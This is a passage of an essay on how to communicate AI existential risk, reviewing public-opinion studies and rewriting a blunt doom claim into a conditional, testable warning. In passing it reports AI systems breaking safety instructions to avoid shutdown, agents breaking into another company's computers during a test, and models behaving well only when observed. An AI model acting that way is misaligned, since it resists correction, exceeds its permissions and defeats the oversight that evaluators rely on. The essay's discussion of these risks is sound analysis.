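Critics often say that warnings of existential risk from AI distract people from the harm it already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic dangers made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about these present problems than about catastrophe.

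*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the website LessWrong, points out that Hoes called the existential warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. She was evidently not looking for a reason to defend the warnings, so the finding is a little more convincing.

The experiments answer the charge for readers, but not for officials and funders, who have limited time and money. A warning could still crowd out other work in a ministry even if voters can worry about two things at once. Tucker and colleagues made this kind of complaint about the UN panel, saying it emphasized catastrophic risk and covered existing harms thinly. That seems exaggerated, because the panel gave whole sections to human rights, the economy, culture and child safety. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what people worried about, not whether they trusted the people warning them.

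Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. In their message tests, people became more concerned when they read about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaign groups, so they have a practical reason to want the right answer but also a stake in the kind of campaign they recommend.

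A campaigner who wants a law mainly because of extinction risk would mislead people by talking only about jobs, and critics who found out could fairly accuse the campaigner of hiding the true aim. Someone who worries about both can say so, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning one will not make people forget the other.

### Rewriting a sentence of doom

Suppose a researcher wants to say, "AI is going to kill us all." That sentence doesn't include a cause that people could change, and no evidence could count against it until it was too late. The researcher can turn it into a conditional warning in five steps.

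This warning states its condition first: "If companies keep making AI agents more capable before anyone knows how to control them reliably, the agents could kill us all." The condition describes a course of action that people can change, but "could" is as vague as Ehrlich's "cannot be excluded".

Next, the researcher adds the evidence and says what it doesn't show, so that critics know which part to dispute: "In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. Nobody has shown that more capable agents would go on to kill people, so that step is my inference."

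The next part of the warning is a probability, such as "I put the chance at 2 to 15 percent this century." This range is invented for the example, though it includes the median of 5 percent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Whoever gives the warning should use their honest estimate and say that it is a personal one, since no tested model can supply the number.

The fourth addition is a finding that would count against the warning: "I would lower that estimate if independent testers with full access found, for two years running, that more capable models broke instructions less often, even when they could not recognise the tests." If that finding is three times as likely when the danger is small as when it is real, a researcher who began at 10 percent should drop to about 3.6 percent. The last condition is needed because a model that behaves well only when it is observed would otherwise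 pass.

The request comes last: "Governments should require companies to give such testers access before releasing their most capable models, and to report serious incidents." Medicines and aircraft already go through independent assessment. The request is proportionate because it costs far less than a ban, would help against fraud and cyberattacks even if extinction is impossible, and would produce evidence that could change the estimate. Such a requirement is also more predictable than an emergency order. According to Tucker and colleagues, a US directive in June 2026 made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days before the government reversed it.

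The warning has grown from 7 words to about 130 and lost a good deal of force. It is now too long for a placard, and a broadcaster will probably cut the doubts, as ABC cut Sagan's. The researcher can limit the damage by keeping a short version in which the condition and the number are hard to separate: "Unless companies learn to control their AI agents, there is a 2 to 15 percent chance that the agents will kill us all this century."

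Some people think the blunt version is more honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Someone who expects everyone to die would consider a range of 2 to 15 percent false and a request for better testing absurdly small. Careful wording can also mislead people who find "2 to 15 percent" reassuring, even though few would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

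The UN panel's leaders have also used stronger language in public than in their report, which is cautious. In a United Nations press release (2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. That is true but, like Ehrlich's phrase, compatible with almost any probability. Readers could reasonably wonder whether the report or the press release was closer to what the two believe.

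The argument for bluntness is strongest against scientists who privately expect disaster but publicly call for more research. It does not justify saying disaster "will" happen when the speaker thinks the chance is 10 percent. If Yudkowsky believes the probability is high, he should say so and give readers his evidence. His wording in *Time* in 2023 was conditional: if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. That prediction specifies a course of action and a rough probability, but it should also include a sign, visible before anyone builds such a system, that would count against it.
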